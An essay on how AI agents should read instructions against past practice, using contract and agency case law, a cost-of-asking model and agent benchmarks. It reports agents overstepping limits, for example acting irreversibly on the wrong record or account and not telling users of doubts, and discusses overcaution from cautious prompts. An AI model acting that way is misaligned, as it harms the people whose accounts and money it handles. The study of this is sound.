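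Rewriting the principles had a larger effect. In another experiment, He and colleagues had a single model apply all twelve strategies and measured how much its answers varied. For a principle about minimising overall threats to humanity, disagreement fell from 0.41 to 0.03 after a small wording change. This fits Schwartz and Scott's advice to put the effort into drafting. But a revision can improve consistency by changing what the principle requires. One automated method turned a duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity into a duty to include a song or rhyme that promotes safety. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

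### Earlier agreements and earlier dealings

In contract law, the parol evidence rule limits the use of earlier agreements to change a written one. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces and explains the version in section 2-202 of the UCC. When the parties intend a document as the final expression of certain terms, neither can contradict those terms with evidence of an earlier agreement, or of an oral agreement made at the same time. If they also intend the document to be complete and exclusive, they can't use such agreements to add terms either.

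In Open Casebook's example, a boat owner and a painter agree orally that he will finish by 1 July. They then sign a note that says only that she will pay him $500 to paint the boat. He finishes on 15 July, and she refuses to pay. A strict court would treat the note as complete, refuse to hear about the oral deadline, and give the painter a reasonable time to finish. A modern court would probably hear the evidence, because the deadline adds to the note without contradicting it. If the note had set a deadline of 15 July, the rule would stop the owner from relying on an earlier agreement for 1 July.

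Section 2-202 treats past dealings differently. It allows a course of dealing, a usage of trade or a course of performance to explain or supplement a final document. A comment in the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, says this holds even for a complete document, as Open Casebook's *Parol evidence rule* shows. If the painter had finished the boat by 1 July in each of the last ten years, a court could consider that when reading a note with no deadline. The distinction makes sense because people who write a final document usually mean to replace their earlier proposals but may still rely on habits they didn't think to mention.

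An agent could draw a similar distinction. If the manager said in March that Halden's invoices should come out of the reserve account, and writes in June "pay Halden from the operating account", the agent should disregard the March remark. It can still follow the habit of sending receipts, because the June instruction doesn't contradict it. So even the legal rule that most limits the use of past dealings to interpret written words allows those dealings to fill many gaps.

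### When the words themselves point to the past

Courts often let past practice override a contract's written terms, rather than only explain or supplement them. In *The Inverted Hierarchy of Contract Interpretation and Supplementation* (1997), the legal scholar Eyal Zamir argued that although express terms officially rank above other sources, courts often rank conduct above text. Bernstein agrees that this happens often, but she considers it a mistake. Zamir's claim about courts therefore doesn't refute her account of what merchants want.

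The two scholars also differ over why conduct departs from contracts. Zamir cited research that found a wide gap between parties' legal rights and their behaviour, and attributed the gap to parties adapting their contracts as their circumstances and wishes changed. Bernstein argues that merchants may keep the gap on purpose, so that they can be generous without giving up their rights. Conduct alone often can't show which explanation fits a particular pair of traders. An agent has the same difficulty when a user lets something pass without comment.

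Back-references such as "as before" raise a simpler problem for the view that words should control. The phrase means nothing without the past, so an agent that wants to follow the words has to look at past practice. Schwartz and Scott's theory allows for this, since they want courts to consider more evidence when the parties ask them to, and "as before" amounts to such a request.

Other phrases can have a private meaning without referring to the past so openly. Hillman (2002), in *More in Defense of U.C.C. Methodology*, quotes a warning that dictionary definitions may trap parties who use a word differently in all their other dealings. If a manager and an agent have always used "settle" to mean "pay and send me a receipt", the dictionary definition will leave out the receipt.

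When the manager simply leaves something out, the words don't direct the agent to past practice, so the case for keeping to them is stronger. But a literal reading isn't always cautious. Read literally, "Settle the Halden invoice" tells the agent to pay the invoice in front of it, which means sending 9,800 euros to an account the company has never used. The instruction doesn't limit the amount or mention the bank details, so the agent's reason to hesitate comes from the six earlier invoices.

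## The view that the agent should check or ask

On this view, an agent that can't tell what an instruction means should find out before it acts. It should read any records that might settle the question and, if they don't, ask the principal. For the Halden invoice, that means comparing the new bank details with the old ones and writing to the manager before any money moves. Past practice and the words of the instruction still count as evidence of what the manager wants, but the manager can usually tell the agent directly.

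### When human agents have to ask

English law once gave agents considerable freedom to act on their own reading of an unclear order. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant had ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and told them that 50 tons more or less didn't matter. They shipped about 400 tons. He refused it, saying he had ordered a single cargo of roughly the full amount. The House of Lords held that the order could also be read as allowing several shipments, and that the merchant was bound because the agents had acted on that reading in good faith. A letter between Liverpool and Mauritius took weeks, so the agents could hardly have checked with him.

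The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) applied a similar rule. If an agent adopts a reasonable reading that the principal didn't intend, the principal bears the loss. This is somewhat fair, since the principal chose the words.

The Court of Appeal qualified the English rule in *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). The dispute concerned a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Indian buyers who had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, and persuaded an Indian court to block payment. European Asian Bank had already paid out on the credit and wanted its money from the bank that issued it. The Court of Appeal ruled for European Asian Bank because the issuing bank had told it unequivocally that it was entitled to act as it did.

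Lord Justice Robert Goff also said of ambiguous instructions in general that, where the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, "it may well be right" for the agent to have it clarified before acting, if there is time, especially with modern communications. He didn't say that an agent must always ask, and he thought it understandable that an agent should expect to act on its instructions without further inquiry.

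The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) quotes Goff's remark and combines it with the rule from *Ireland v Livingston*. An agent who acts on an honest and reasonable understanding of an instruction commits no breach of contract. But relying on that understanding must also be reasonable, and sometimes that requires the agent to ask first. The court gives the example of a customer who sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque, with the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held in 1926 that the bank should have noticed the likely mistake and asked. The House of Lords later found that the bank hadn't been careless on the facts, though it didn't doubt that a bank owes its customer this kind of care.

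American law states the duty more firmly. The Restatement (Second) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of agency law, protects an agent who misreads an ambiguous instruction in good faith, but only if the agent has no notice of the facts that make it ambiguous. Under comment c to section 44, an agent who should realise that the instruction has conflicting interpretations "ordinarily … is not authorized to act" and should get more definite instructions. So an agent who sees the ambiguity and guesses anyway ordinarily acts without authority, even if the guess is sensible.

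The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970) shows how this works when an agent has a routine. William Gardenhire and his former wife had sold land for $18,000, mostly payable in monthly instalments of $200 or more. He told the title company that handled the money to pass his share of each instalment to her as support for their three children. The company did so for about a year, until the buyers paid off the remaining $9,749.31 at once, as their contract allowed. The company sent her that money too. A year later Gardenhire learned that the children were in foster care and tried to stop the payments, but none remained.

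Gardenhire had written that the arrangement might continue until the whole balance was gone, which gave the company some support. But he had also described the payments as monthly child support, which would be strange to pay as a lump sum. The company's routine for handling $200 a month also didn't settle what to do with nearly fifty times that amount. The Arizona Court of Appeals held that once the company faced the ambiguity in his wording, it had a duty to contact him.

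### Instructions that are vague on purpose

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that an agent's instructions are often, if not always, open to interpretation. An agent that had to ask about every ambiguity would get little done. Kolt applies the law of human agents to AI systems and draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which requires an agent to infer the principal's wishes reasonably from the principal's language, conduct and situation. An agent that looks at past dealings is therefore doing part of what the law requires. In some circumstances, it must also ask for clarification.

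Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as reporter for that Restatement, points out that a principal may leave an instruction vague on purpose. The principal may think the agent's training will make it better able to decide when the time comes, or that nobody could list every contingency in advance. An agent that asks can then hand back a decision the principal meant to delegate. Kolt likewise notes that seeking clarification burdens the principal and can undermine the value of delegating.

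His own suggestion is partly about training. An AI agent that is uncertain about its principal's goals is more likely to ask, and so more likely to act on what the principal values. This is plausible, but an uncertain agent still needs a way to tell which doubts are worth asking about.

### Look, ask, or tell

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from presupposition, the idea that also explains what "as before" takes for granted. A request to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits the description. An agent's search can show that this assumption is false.

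On this view, an agent may act only if it has dealt with every claim the act relies on. It can confirm that a claim is true, as when a search that lists every match returns only one. It can ask the user, who then settles the claim or explicitly authorises the act as it stands. Or it can act and tell the user about the doubt while the act can still be undone. An act that meets this standard is licensed, and any other is an overreach.

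"Seeing" is defined here in terms of the agent's evidence, which is the set of all situations that could have produced what it has observed. A claim is settled if it is true in every one of those situations, refuted if it is false in every one, and open otherwise. For the Halden agent, the claim might be that the new bank account belongs to Halden. The invoice could have come from a supplier that has changed banks or from a thief who has copied its letterhead, so the claim stays open however often the agent rereads the invoice.

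Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents meet the standard with 16 task templates from 14 domains. Each gave the agent a search tool, a tool for opening a record, and one action that it couldn't undo. The instruction stayed the same while the search results varied. They ran 36 earlier agents, built on models from many vendors, 80 times in each condition, and also tested three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The agents went ahead with the action in the following share of runs:

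| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96% to 100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents mostly stopped when they could see both reservations, but they acted more than half the time when they saw only one reservation and a count of two. Most could report the count correctly when asked separately. Some mentioned it in their reasoning and then cancelled the reservation they could see. The newest models opened the second record every time the count showed there was one, and they never acted after that.

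When nothing showed that a second record existed, though, the newest models acted almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could fix this. If everything an agent is allowed to read looks the same in two situations, the agent must have the same probability of acting before its first question in both. Telling it to be careful lowers that probability equally in both, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. In their tests, a line in the prompt that limited agents to what the user's words authorised reduced the rate at which the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9% when the search gave a count. The same line made most of them at least 20 percentage points less likely to act when only one record existed.

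The proof implies that if an agent has only the stored note about Halden and the new invoice, a cautious prompt will make it hesitate over honest invoices as often as fraudulent ones.

### Wrong accounts and useful questions

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary business. They took 87 customer service tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark set in an online shop, and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first match. When that was the other customer, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether it was the right account. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth of conversations.

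A lookup that returned both customers reduced these errors to about 5% of conversations, but the agents often revealed one customer's details to the other while trying to tell them apart. The best fix was a lookup that released an account only if the customer gave the matching street address. This prevented changes to the wrong account as long as the customer gave their true address, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

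Asking was useful here because the answer could distinguish the two accounts. In the other conversations, the two newest models sometimes raised a doubt about the account and changed it anyway. They made 14 such changes, ten of them after an answer that couldn't distinguish the customers and none after an answer that could. Asking what street the user lives on is a much stronger check than asking whether the account is theirs.

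Users can make checking easier by saying what they assume. In a second set of tasks, an instruction relied on a record being empty, such as a folder to delete, when it actually contained one item. Agents that saw a count of that item acted in 67% of runs when the user hadn't said the folder was empty, but in only 28% when the user had. Stating an assumption about some other record backfired. Adding "there is only one" to a request raised the rate of action from 65% to 78%, even though the search had counted two. A manager who writes "pay Halden at the same account as before" is making a claim about the payment itself, which the agent can check against the last invoice.

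These experiments concern duplicate records and false statements, and none involved an appeal to past practice. They are still informative about such appeals, because there too the agent must compare what the user assumes with what the records show. They are also a fairly hard test, because an agent that cancelled first could not undo the cancellation by admitting the mistake afterwards.

### When a question is worth its cost

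Zhao and colleagues require an agent to check or ask however unlikely it is that something is wrong. That standard is sensible for deleting a stranger's account but excessive for choosing an invoice's expense category, and a manager would soon tire of an agent that followed it.

Decision theory offers a more flexible rule. Let *q* be the probability that past practice is what the principal meant, *L* the loss if it wasn't, and *c* the cost of asking, which includes the interruption and any delay. Acting on past practice has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*. Asking costs *c*, if the answer is reliable. The agent should therefore act without asking when

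(1 − *q*)*L* < *c*

or, equivalently, when *q* is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*. If the possible loss is smaller than the cost of the question, the agent should never ask.

Suppose asking the Halden manager a question costs 5 euros in time and distraction. The company has always recorded these invoices under "maintenance", and the agent is 90% sure that it should do so again. A mistake would cost 20 euros to correct at the end of the month. The expected cost of acting is 0.1 × 20, or 2 euros, so the agent should record the invoice without asking. The same is true at any confidence above 75%.

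Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that the manager wants it to pay the invoice at the new account. If it is wrong, the company loses 9,800 euros. The expected cost of paying is 0.05 × 9,800, or 490 euros, which is nearly a hundred times the cost of the question. The agent would need to be more than 99.9% sure for paying without asking to make sense. Six similar payments may raise *q*, but are unlikely to raise it that far when the bank details have changed.

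The rule depends on numbers that an agent can only estimate, and the estimates matter most where they are hardest to make. An agent that is overconfident in its reading of a routine will estimate *q* too high and skip the question it most needed to ask. But the thresholds in the two cases differ so much that rough estimates are enough to distinguish the cases. Checking before applying the rule also makes sense, since comparing two invoices takes almost no effort and may change *q* a great deal.

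### Acting first and telling the principal

The agent may also be able to act in a way it can reverse, and tell the principal at once. The cost then has several parts. The principal must read the message, at a cost *d*. If the agent guessed wrong, the principal will usually notice and undo the action at a cost *u*, but with probability *m* will miss the message and suffer the full loss. The expected cost is

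*d* + (1 − *q*)[(1 − *m*)*u* + *mL*]

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a user who has always flown to Madrid in the morning wants another morning flight, and the wrong flight would cost 200 euros. Booking it without comment has an expected cost of 20 euros, and asking costs 5 euros. But if the airline allows free cancellation for a day, the agent could book the flight and tell the user. If reading the message costs 1 euro, cancelling costs 2 euros of effort, and the user misses one message in ten, this has an expected cost of about 3.20 euros, which is less than the cost of asking.

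The same approach doesn't work well enough for the Halden payment. If the agent schedules the payment for tomorrow and tells the manager today, the one-in-ten chance that the manager misses the message still leaves an expected cost of about 50 euros. That is far better than paying at once but much worse than asking. Silence after the message wouldn't show that the manager approved, because the manager may have been in meetings all day.

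Agents also have to send the message, and they often don't. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents an action they could undo, those that had held back before became more willing to act. Of the 12 agents that acted after a search counted two matches, 11 told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Being able to undo the action did not make agents more likely to tell the user, so a developer who relies on this option would do well to have the software send the message automatically.

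### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The general rules that AI companies write for their models are closer to a rule of asking when the stakes are high than to a duty to ask every time. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells a model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. In most cases the model should make a reasonable attempt, say what it assumed, and invite a correction. It should lean toward asking when a mistake would be serious, such as before an agent takes a step that is hard to reverse.

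Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026, says Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also says Claude should respect standards the user hasn't stated. For example, a programmer who asks for a fix probably wants it in the language the project already uses. Past practice therefore has a role in interpretation, though the constitution has no rule for a phrase like "as before".

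Waiting for a person can waste hours on a long task, so the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It calls for the most caution just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. An accounts agent following this advice could ask about Halden's bank details and process the other invoices while it waited.

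Because both documents leave the estimates to the model, two models can follow the same text and ask very different numbers of questions, as they do in tests.

### How much questions improve the work

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what agents gain by asking. They took tasks that agents could complete from full instructions and removed one or two details, such as a threshold, a file location or the form of the final product. In some runs, the agent could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details and answered questions only about them.

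On 100 tasks that required agents to use a variety of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every task when given the full instructions, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. With details removed from the instructions, it succeeded on 47%, or 78% when it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 improved by a similar amount, from 42% to 74%, but asked many more questions. It asked at least one in 97% of runs, compared with 73% for Opus, and gained only about half as much per question.

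Asking more questions sometimes helped. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and didn't improve on its 79%. The models are about a year old, so their behavior may have changed. The large gains are less surprising given that Pu and colleagues chose many of the tasks because agents kept failing without the missing detail. Real users also forget things, answer late, and sometimes don't know the answer.

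Agents did ask less when told that questions would be disruptive. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. With the busy user, it asked 124 questions instead of 266 and kept about two-thirds of the benefit. This is roughly what the cost rule recommends. Pu and colleagues endorse the same principle but leave a full cost-benefit calculation to later work.

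They found that agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file", but were sometimes more likely to notice the gap and ask when the detail was deleted entirely. A back-reference such as "as before" could also mislead agents, because a phrase like "the usual account" seems to specify an account even if the agent doesn't know which one is usual. An agent that finds something vaguely suitable in its records may use it without asking.

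### When the answer is always yes

People who receive too many questions may stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. If users give most of those approvals automatically, the prompts take time and provide little protection, and the agent can later cite a permission that nobody really considered.

The figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly all of the proposed actions if nearly all of them were harmless. A better measure would be how often users approve an action they would have rejected if they had read about it properly. But a high approval rate does suggest that many of the prompts weren't worth sending, and a person who has already approved forty prompts in a morning is unlikely to read the next one closely.

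Suppose that when the agent proposes something the principal doesn't want, the principal approves it anyway with probability *e*. Asking then prevents only a share 1 − *e* of the expected loss, so it is worth the cost when

(1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*

Even if the Halden manager approved nine out of ten bad payments, a question would save 49 euros on average and cost 5. The question about the Madrid flight would save only 2 euros with the same manager, so the agent shouldn't ask it. Automatic approval is therefore a reason to drop the minor questions and keep the major ones. Asking fewer questions may also lower *e*, since a manager who hears from the agent twice a week will probably read what it sends.

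The form of the question matters too, because a manager can approve a request for permission without thinking but has to look at the accounts to answer "which of these two accounts?" The problem is even harder when the principal has read the question and shares the mistake behind it. In *Philipp*, criminals had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before each of the two transfers to check that she wanted to go ahead, and she said yes both times. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to question an instruction that its customer had clearly given, however unwise the payment.

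An accounts agent that asks "Shall I pay Halden 9,800 euros?" may get the same kind of answer. The manager knows that Halden sends invoices, expects to pay them, and may not have noticed anything unusual about this one. The agent would do better to tell the manager that the invoice is more than twice the usual amount and lists a new bank account, and to ask the manager to confirm the details by calling Halden at a phone number from an earlier invoice.

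## What turns past conduct into an established practice

All three views give past practice some weight, if only as something to check before asking, so they all need a way to tell an established practice from a few isolated events. Six payments to Halden look like a practice and one would not, but it is hard to say how many are enough. Courts have faced the same difficulty, often because a business wanted to rely on printed conditions that nobody had mentioned when the contract was made.

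### A ferry, a feed merchant and a garage

In October 1960, a farm manager on the Scottish island of Islay asked his brother-in-law to send his car to the mainland with the shipping company MacBrayne. The crew steered the ship into a rock, and it sank with the car, which was worth £480. MacBrayne normally had customers sign a "risk note", several thousand words of small print that freed it from liability for negligence. That day the purser forgot to ask for a signature. The company argued that its conditions applied anyway, because both men had shipped goods with it before. The farm manager had done so four times and signed every time. His brother-in-law had done so a number of times, and had sometimes signed and sometimes not.

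In *McCutcheon v David MacBrayne Ltd* (1964), the House of Lords ruled against MacBrayne. Lord Reid imagined a bystander asking both sides whether they meant to leave out the usual conditions this time. If both would honestly have to answer "Of course not", a court may read the conditions in. McCutcheon's brother-in-law could not have given that answer, because he hadn't always signed the company's form and didn't know what the conditions were. Lord Pearce said that people can expect the same result only if the conduct has been consistent, and MacBrayne had departed from its own practice of insisting on a written contract. Lord Devlin went further, saying that ninety-nine contracts on the same form would not by themselves affect a hundredth made without it. They would matter only if they proved that the customer actually knew the term and agreed to it.

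Four years later, the same court, the House of Lords, considered a much longer run of dealings in *Henry Kendall & Sons (A Firm) v William Lillico & Sons Ltd* (1968). Young pheasants on a game farm had died from feed containing Brazilian groundnuts, on which a mould had produced a poison. The farm sued SAPPA, which had mixed the feed, and SAPPA sued its supplier, Grimsdale. SAPPA had bought from Grimsdale three or four times a month for three years. Each time they agreed the sale orally, and within a day or so Grimsdale sent a "sold note" with a condition that made the buyer responsible for hidden defects.

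SAPPA had received more than a hundred of these notes and never objected. It had not read the condition but knew that the notes had conditions on the back, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in *Terms implied as a result of previous dealings*. The Lords held that the condition was part of the contract, because a reasonable seller who had sent so many notes without complaint had good cause to think that the buyer accepted them. This largely removed Lord Devlin's requirement of actual knowledge.

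Walter Hollier had far fewer dealings with his garage. In March 1970 he telephoned to arrange a repair to his car, and while it was at the garage, faulty wiring caused a fire that damaged it. The garage relied on a line at the foot of its usual invoice disclaiming responsibility for fire damage. Nobody had mentioned the invoice on the telephone. Hollier had used the garage for repairs or servicing three or four times in five years and had signed the invoice at least twice, once in a hurry less than two months earlier.

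In the Court of Appeal case *Hollier v Rambler Motors (A.M.C.) Ltd* (1971), Lord Justice Salmon doubted that a customer's few transactions with a garage over a long period amounted to a course of dealing. He knew of no case in which anybody had argued that such infrequent transactions could add a term to an oral contract. He also thought the garage's disclaimer would not have helped it even as part of the contract, since an ordinary customer wouldn't take it to excuse the garage's own negligence. So even a well-established practice covers only what the other side could reasonably have understood by it.

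### Two credits for damaged boxes

Article 9 of the UN sales convention (CISG), a treaty that governs many sales between businesses in different countries, binds the parties to "any practices which they have established between themselves" (CISG-online, *Art. 9 CISG*). This applies whether or not others in the trade do the same. Article 9 does not specify how many dealings are needed to establish a practice.

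In the *Pizza boxes case* (2000), the Amtsgericht Duisburg, a German local court, held that two occasions were too few to establish a practice, because a practice requires conduct of some duration and frequency. According to CISG-online's *Case 360*, an Italian manufacturer had twice given a German customer credit for pizza boxes that arrived damaged, and the customer relied on those credits as a practice when the carrier damaged a further delivery. The jury in *Nanakuli* had found two occasions enough, but there the rest of the local trade supported the same reading.

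| Case | Earlier dealings | How consistent they were | Did they bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McCutcheon* | Four by the owner, a number by his brother-in-law | The owner always signed, his brother-in-law only sometimes | No |
| *Kendall* | More than 100 in three years | The same note after every sale, never an objection | Yes |
| *Hollier* | Three or four in five years | The customer signed at least twice | No |
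| *Pizza boxes* | Two | The seller gave credit both times | No |

The cases differ in more than the number of earlier dealings, so it would be a mistake to look for a threshold between four and a hundred. The disputed sale in *Kendall* followed the same steps as all the earlier ones, but in *McCutcheon* and *Hollier* the business had left out the step that brought its conditions into the earlier contracts. Lord Pearce's reasoning suggests that even a hundred signed risk notes might not have protected MacBrayne.

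The three English and Scottish disputes also concerned terms that took away a right the customer would otherwise have had. Courts have good reason to demand a lot of evidence before reading such a term into a contract. An agent could reasonably infer how its principal likes a report laid out after only two or three occasions, because that inference takes nothing away from anyone.

### What counting can show

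The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a run of identical events should raise our expectation of another. His result, the rule of succession, starts from a fixed but unknown chance *p* that an occasion turns out a certain way, such as that the manager wants Halden paid from the operating account. Before any evidence, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* such occasions in a row is *p*ⁿ, so a run of them makes high values of *p* more plausible. The estimated chance that the next occasion will be the same is the average of *p* under these new weights:

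∫*p*ⁿ⁺¹d*p* / ∫*p*ⁿd*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The estimate is 1/2 with no evidence, 2/3 after one occasion, 7/8 after six and 21/22, or about 95%, after twenty. More generally, if *s* of the *n* occasions went the usual way, it is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A single exception is therefore expensive. Five out of six gives 3/4, which is no better than two out of two.

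The formula contains no point at which conduct becomes a practice. Each occasion adds a little less than the one before, and how many are enough depends on what the agent wants to do. Under the rule that an agent should ask when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of the question, it can act on a run of *n* occasions once

*L*/(*n* + 2) < *c*

where *L* is the loss if the agent is wrong and *c* is the cost of asking. For the expense category of the Halden invoice, where a mistake costs 20 euros and a question 5, three consistent occasions are enough. For a payment that could lose 9,800 euros, the agent would need 1,959. At one invoice a month, that would take more than 163 years.

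An agent may have general knowledge that the formula leaves out. Most companies pay their suppliers from an operating account, so it would be odd to start at one half. The agent can treat such knowledge as extra occasions it has already seen. If it counts the knowledge as eight occasions, six real payments bring the estimate to 15/16 instead of 7/8.

The other assumptions are harder to repair. The formula requires someone to decide what counts as "the same again", and counting doesn't help with that decision. All six Halden payments fit both "the manager wants Halden's bill paid in full" and "the manager wants about 4,000 euros sent to Halden's old account", so the formula gives each description a 7/8 chance of holding for the next invoice. But that invoice is for 9,800 euros and names a new account, so the two descriptions can't both hold, and their chances can't add up to 14/8.

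The chance *p* must also stay the same from one occasion to the next. Suppose an agent has booked twenty morning flights to Madrid for a user who had meetings there before lunch. The formula puts the chance that the user wants another morning flight at 21/22. If the meetings have stopped, the twenty flights are no longer good evidence of what the user wants. The agent would do better to ask why the user took morning flights, or to check the calendar.

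Finally, each occasion must provide new evidence of what the user wants. The user may have chosen a morning flight once, after which the agent copied its own last booking nineteen times. The log then contains twenty morning flights, but the user chose only the first, so the estimate should be 2/3. An agent that treats its own repetitions as evidence will grow more confident with each one for no good reason. Someone could also stage the repetition to make it look like an established practice.

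### Why the other side must know and be able to object

The UCC counts repeated conduct as a course of performance only if the other party knew about it and could have objected. An agreement depends on what both sides understood, and repetition shows only what one side does, so a court also needs evidence about the side that did nothing.

Silence can provide such evidence, but only from someone who would probably have spoken up if they had minded. Suppose a manager would complain four times out of five about conduct they disliked. If they see the conduct and don't complain, the odds that they are content with it become five times higher. If they never see it, they will be silent whether they are content or not, so their silence leaves the odds unchanged, however often the conduct is repeated. Silence also provides little or no evidence when the manager sees the conduct but has no practical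 way to object.

In the Halden case, the manager received a receipt for each of the six payments and could have told the agent to stop sending them, so sending receipts is a strong candidate for an established practice. So are the details shown on the receipts, such as the amount and the payee. But if the agent chose the expense category itself, in a ledger the manager never opens, then six entries under "maintenance" show only the agent's habit, not what the manager wants.

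It also matters who accepted the past conduct. In *McCutcheon*, the car's owner had made three of his four earlier shipments for his employer, and those were goods of a different kind. Lord Reid doubted that they could establish a course of dealing with the owner himself. An agent that works for several people in a company can easily mistake one person's acceptance for another's, because its memory may record that "the user" accepted something without recording which user.

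English law treats silence as acceptance more readily than Lord Devlin did. SAPPA never read the sold notes, despite a hundred chances to do so, but it was still bound by them. The Court of Appeal later explained that the seller could not be expected to know they had gone unread. This reasoning is fair to a merchant who posts a document and hears nothing back. It is less convincing for an agent whose principal never opens its weekly summary, because the agent can often tell that the summary is unread. If it knows this, it has no grounds for taking the principal's silence as approval.

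### Questions that repetition alone can't answer

Chen and colleagues found that personal agents stored proposals as confirmed information even though their users had never accepted them. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents can avoid this and similar mistakes when they infer habits from a long history. The benchmark contains 114 synthetic users, 37,152 sessions and 3,328 questions about food, finance, software and travel. Each question presents a new request and four possible actions, only one of which is supported by the user's history.

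The histories include sessions designed to mislead the agent. In the food domain, ten sessions relate to each habit. The user picks an option from an earlier list and confirms it three more times. Two other sessions show the limits of the habit, one has the user make a one-time exception, and in one the user rejects a suggestion from the assistant. In another session, the subject comes up but the user decides nothing. In finance and software, users also replace old habits with new ones, and a question may be about the user's standing choice on a particular date.

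One user normally has raw vegetables cut into diagonal slivers, but has accepted uneven cubes for a platter that people share and eat from piece by piece, and half-moons for one salad packed in advance. An agent is asked how to cut cucumber and carrot for a platter. The correct answer is cubes. An agent that picked the cut the user has confirmed most often would choose slivers, and one that remembered the salad but forgot that it was an exception might choose half-moons.

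Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests with two models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither was among the strongest available at the time, so better models may score higher. They tested each model with eight memory systems, which select what to keep from past sessions and what to retrieve for a new request. The best combination, A-MEM with GLM, chose the right action 33.61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Simply searching the history for sessions similar to the request did almost as well, at 33.21%. GLM did better with a compressed version of the whole history, at 41.98%, which suggests that the memory systems were losing information the model could have used.

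The memory systems seldom retrieved all the relevant sessions. In tests of six systems with a smaller Qwen model, the first five sessions retrieved included at least one relevant session for about 40% of the questions, but covered only 11% to 14% of the relevant sessions. Finding only one is often useless, because "Select the second option" can't be interpreted without the session that listed the options, and a habit can mislead without the later session that replaced it.

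Better retrieval would not have solved the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues also handed the larger Qwen model the relevant sessions, and in a separate test told it the user's current habit and the action it required. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| What Qwen3-235B-A22B had to work with | Food | Finance | Software | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 22 | 24 | 25 | 28 |
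| A-MEM | 43 | 22 | 26 | 41 |
| The relevant sessions | 58 | 43 | 39 | 56 |
| The habit and the required action | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The last row isn't surprising, since the model had practically been given the answer. The row above it is more informative, because the model saw only the relevant sessions and still chose the wrong action about half the time. Human reviewers read similar packets of evidence for a sample of the questions. When they gave an answer, they chose the intended action in at least 88% of cases, and in nearly all cases outside the travel domain. The evidence was therefore usually sufficient, and the model misread it.

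The scores make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. Every question in finance and software combines two or three habits, and an agent that gets each of two habits right two times out of three will get both right only 44% of the time. The histories are also synthetic and contain more traps than most people's real histories. And because the agents had to pick one of four actions, they couldn't ask the user, which would often have been sensible.

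### Keeping an open question out of the profile

Many of these errors start when a system records a habit too early. If a memory system must either turn each new event into a statement about the user or discard it, it will record some accidents as habits and miss the beginnings of some real changes. *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) proposes storing the possible interpretations separately and waiting instead.

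Kim and colleagues give the example of a fantasy fan who rates a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. The fan may be losing interest in fantasy, or may not care much for drawing guides. If the fan later gives five stars to a fantasy novel and three to another drawing guide, those ratings support the second explanation. In the book ratings they examined, 6.3% were low ratings in a genre that the user usually rated highly. After 64% of these, the user gave the genre four stars or more again within the next ten ratings, compared with 78% after a high rating. A low rating is therefore some evidence that the user's taste has changed, but it would usually be wrong to conclude that the user had lost interest in the genre.

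The UAPM system keeps three sets of notes on each user. The Profile holds claims with enough support, each marked as general or limited to certain circumstances. The Buffer holds unconfirmed interpretations, along with the evidence for and against them and what would settle them. The Rulebook holds rules about how much evidence to require from that user. The model that carries out the task sees only the Profile, so an unconfirmed interpretation can't affect what it does. A separate model manages the notes and can move an interpretation from the Buffer to the Profile or use it as evidence for another change.

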